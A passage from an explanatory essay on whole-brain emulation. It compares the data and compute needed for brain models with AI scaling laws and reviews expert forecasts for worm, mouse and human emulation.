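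Even a complete map and a complete recording might not be enough. If two neurons always fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Researchers can't tell which just by watching, so they have to activate or silence one neuron and see what happens to the other. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want many more experiments that disturb the brain, with the recordings and the wiring map coming from the same animal.

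In the best attempt so far, researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks and then imaged its brain for mapping. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and cost over $10 million. The team also published a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the fish's future neural activity, which gives brain modellers the kind of shared target that AI developers have had for decades.

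### How computing power could still help

Computing power can help produce the missing data. In the 1970s the biologists mapping the worm tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it too weak, and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that the first worm map took a decade, while by 2021 researchers had completed eight in two years, a 40-fold speedup. Image-recognition networks now do most of the tracing, and they became practical because of the same GPUs that made AlexNet possible.

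In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool trained to recognize what real neurons look like and reject implausible connections, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as imaging. This saving is the best argument for a link between hardware and brain models, but the link is indirect and also depends on microscopes, tissue chemistry and staff, which have their own rates of progress.

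Jain and Lichtman also think AI could estimate what the maps leave out. A model trained on tissue with both wiring and activity data might learn to infer a synapse's strength from its appearance, then do the same for brains whose activity nobody can record. This seems plausible for some properties, but it would be harder for neuropeptides and other signals that don't show up in an ordinary electron microscope image.

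Fitting a model also takes far more computing than running it. A modeller who changes one connection strength at a time would need 15 million runs to learn how each of the fly's merged connections affects the error. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer simulators that compute all the effects in a single backward pass, as AI training does.

Suppose a modeller has 100 seconds of recordings, goes through them 100,000 times, and needs twice as long for each backward pass as for the simulation itself. That is equivalent to simulating 30 million seconds:

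- **Fruit fly:** A gaming card took 0.27 seconds to simulate one second of the PD14 network, which has more connections than the fly's brain. At that speed the fitting would take about three months on one card.
- **Mouse cortex in detail:** Fugaku took up to 32 seconds for each simulated second, so the same fitting would take about 30 years on one of the world's largest supercomputers.

So a lack of computing power isn't what prevents researchers from fitting insect models, but it would seriously hinder fitting detailed models of mammals if the data existed. The calculation also assumes that the whole history of a run fits in memory, which may not be true.

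Defenders of very large simulations also argue that such runs reveal software and hardware problems early. Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, thinks that scientists learn more about the computer than about the brain from these simulations. A big run can show whether adding processors still shortens the running time, or whether communication between them has become the limit. CerebroSim's developers clearly benefited from earlier work of this kind. But Colombo doubts that adding biological detail will explain intelligent behaviour unless researchers also have ideas about what the brain's circuits compute.

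The simulations of 2012 support him. IBM's Compass simulated over 500 billion neurons but performed no task. That year Chris Eliasmith's group published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million neurons, 200,000 times fewer, that could recognise handwritten digits and remember short lists. Its designers had started from a theory of how groups of neurons might carry out such tasks. Colombo considers this approach promising, though a network designed to do tasks isn't necessarily organised like a brain.

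### Why AI improved with computing power

A language model is trained on a simple task, predicting the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Any text can be used to train or test the model, and none of it has to be recorded from a living animal. The loss also changes smoothly enough with the model's parameters that the training program can reduce it by gradient descent.

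In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how the loss changes when developers use more computing power. Over many orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen model size, they found approximately

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. If the loss starts at 2.0, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.5% to about 17%. This is a scaling law, and it let developers estimate from small, cheap runs what a much larger one would achieve. Investors could then fund big runs with some confidence in the result.

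Brain modellers have no comparable law linking computing power to better models. Their goal is also harder. A language model can use any parameters that predict text well, even if it works nothing like a brain, but an emulation has to produce the right behaviour through the right internal processes. The walking "sphinx" produced the right behaviour without the right processes.

The weak claim also held up better in AI. A Cray-2 would have needed about 15 years to train AlexNet. A leading supercomputer of the early 2000s could have trained it in a day, but ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs AlexNet learned from, appeared only in 2009, and AlexNet followed in 2012. AlexNet thus came about a decade after the hardware was available, compared with a delay of 40 years so far for the worm, and a lack of data caused part of the delay here too.

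Money may also explain some of the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, or about $10 billion in total. Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Better results in AI attracted money for more hardware, which accounts for part of the correlation between hardware and progress.

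### Limits of the scaling laws

The returns from scaling diminish quickly. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The trend must also flatten eventually, because text is never completely predictable.

Extra compute helps much less without extra data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study compared two models trained with similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. The study concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which for Chinchilla meant 20 tokens per parameter.

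AI training could therefore also run short of data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 15 trillion parameters would train on all of it once, using about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take two and a half years at fivefold annual growth. A shortage of text probably won't stop progress, because developers can repeat text, generate new text or rely more on reinforcement learning, but these methods may not follow the same scaling law.

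A lower loss also doesn't always mean a more capable model, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. And better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so a forecast based on hardware alone would have predicted much slower progress than AI made. The strong claim is roughly right for the loss of models trained with a fixed method on plentiful data, but it is less reliable for what models will be able to do.

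### When experts expect emulations

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
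|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent thus expected the worm to be emulated almost 60 years after its wiring was published, and didn't think of hardware as the main constraint. The answers are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list of years, where the choices next to 2125 were 2095 and 2150. Only 7% of the larger invited group responded, and 12% of the smaller group, who were memory specialists. The invitation didn't mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample.

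Survey respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation made from a preserved brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median was 40% with a detailed structural map and only general data on the species' neurons, and it rose to 62% with recordings made from the same animal before its death.

People who work on emulation expect it sooner. In 2026 Schons guessed that a good model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could slip by 20 to 50 years, which would bring it close to the survey's range. An article from the Allen Institute in May 2026 also gives three to eight years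 for the fly and zebrafish and a few decades for humans, but it reports on the project that Schons led, so it isn't a separate estimate.

The forecasts also differ in what they count as success. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, without any individual's memories or personality. His version should be easier to build, so some of the gap between the predicted dates may not be a real disagreement.

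Respondents to the survey's question about dates weren't told whether to assume that AI will speed up research. Some may have allowed for it and others not, and all of them answered before AI's rapid progress in mathematics and science in 2026. Schons, who did consider it, expects AI to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. For worms and flies, labs could get around some of this by running many microscopes at once, but that wouldn't solve the problem for mice, since no current microscope can see most of a living mouse's brain.
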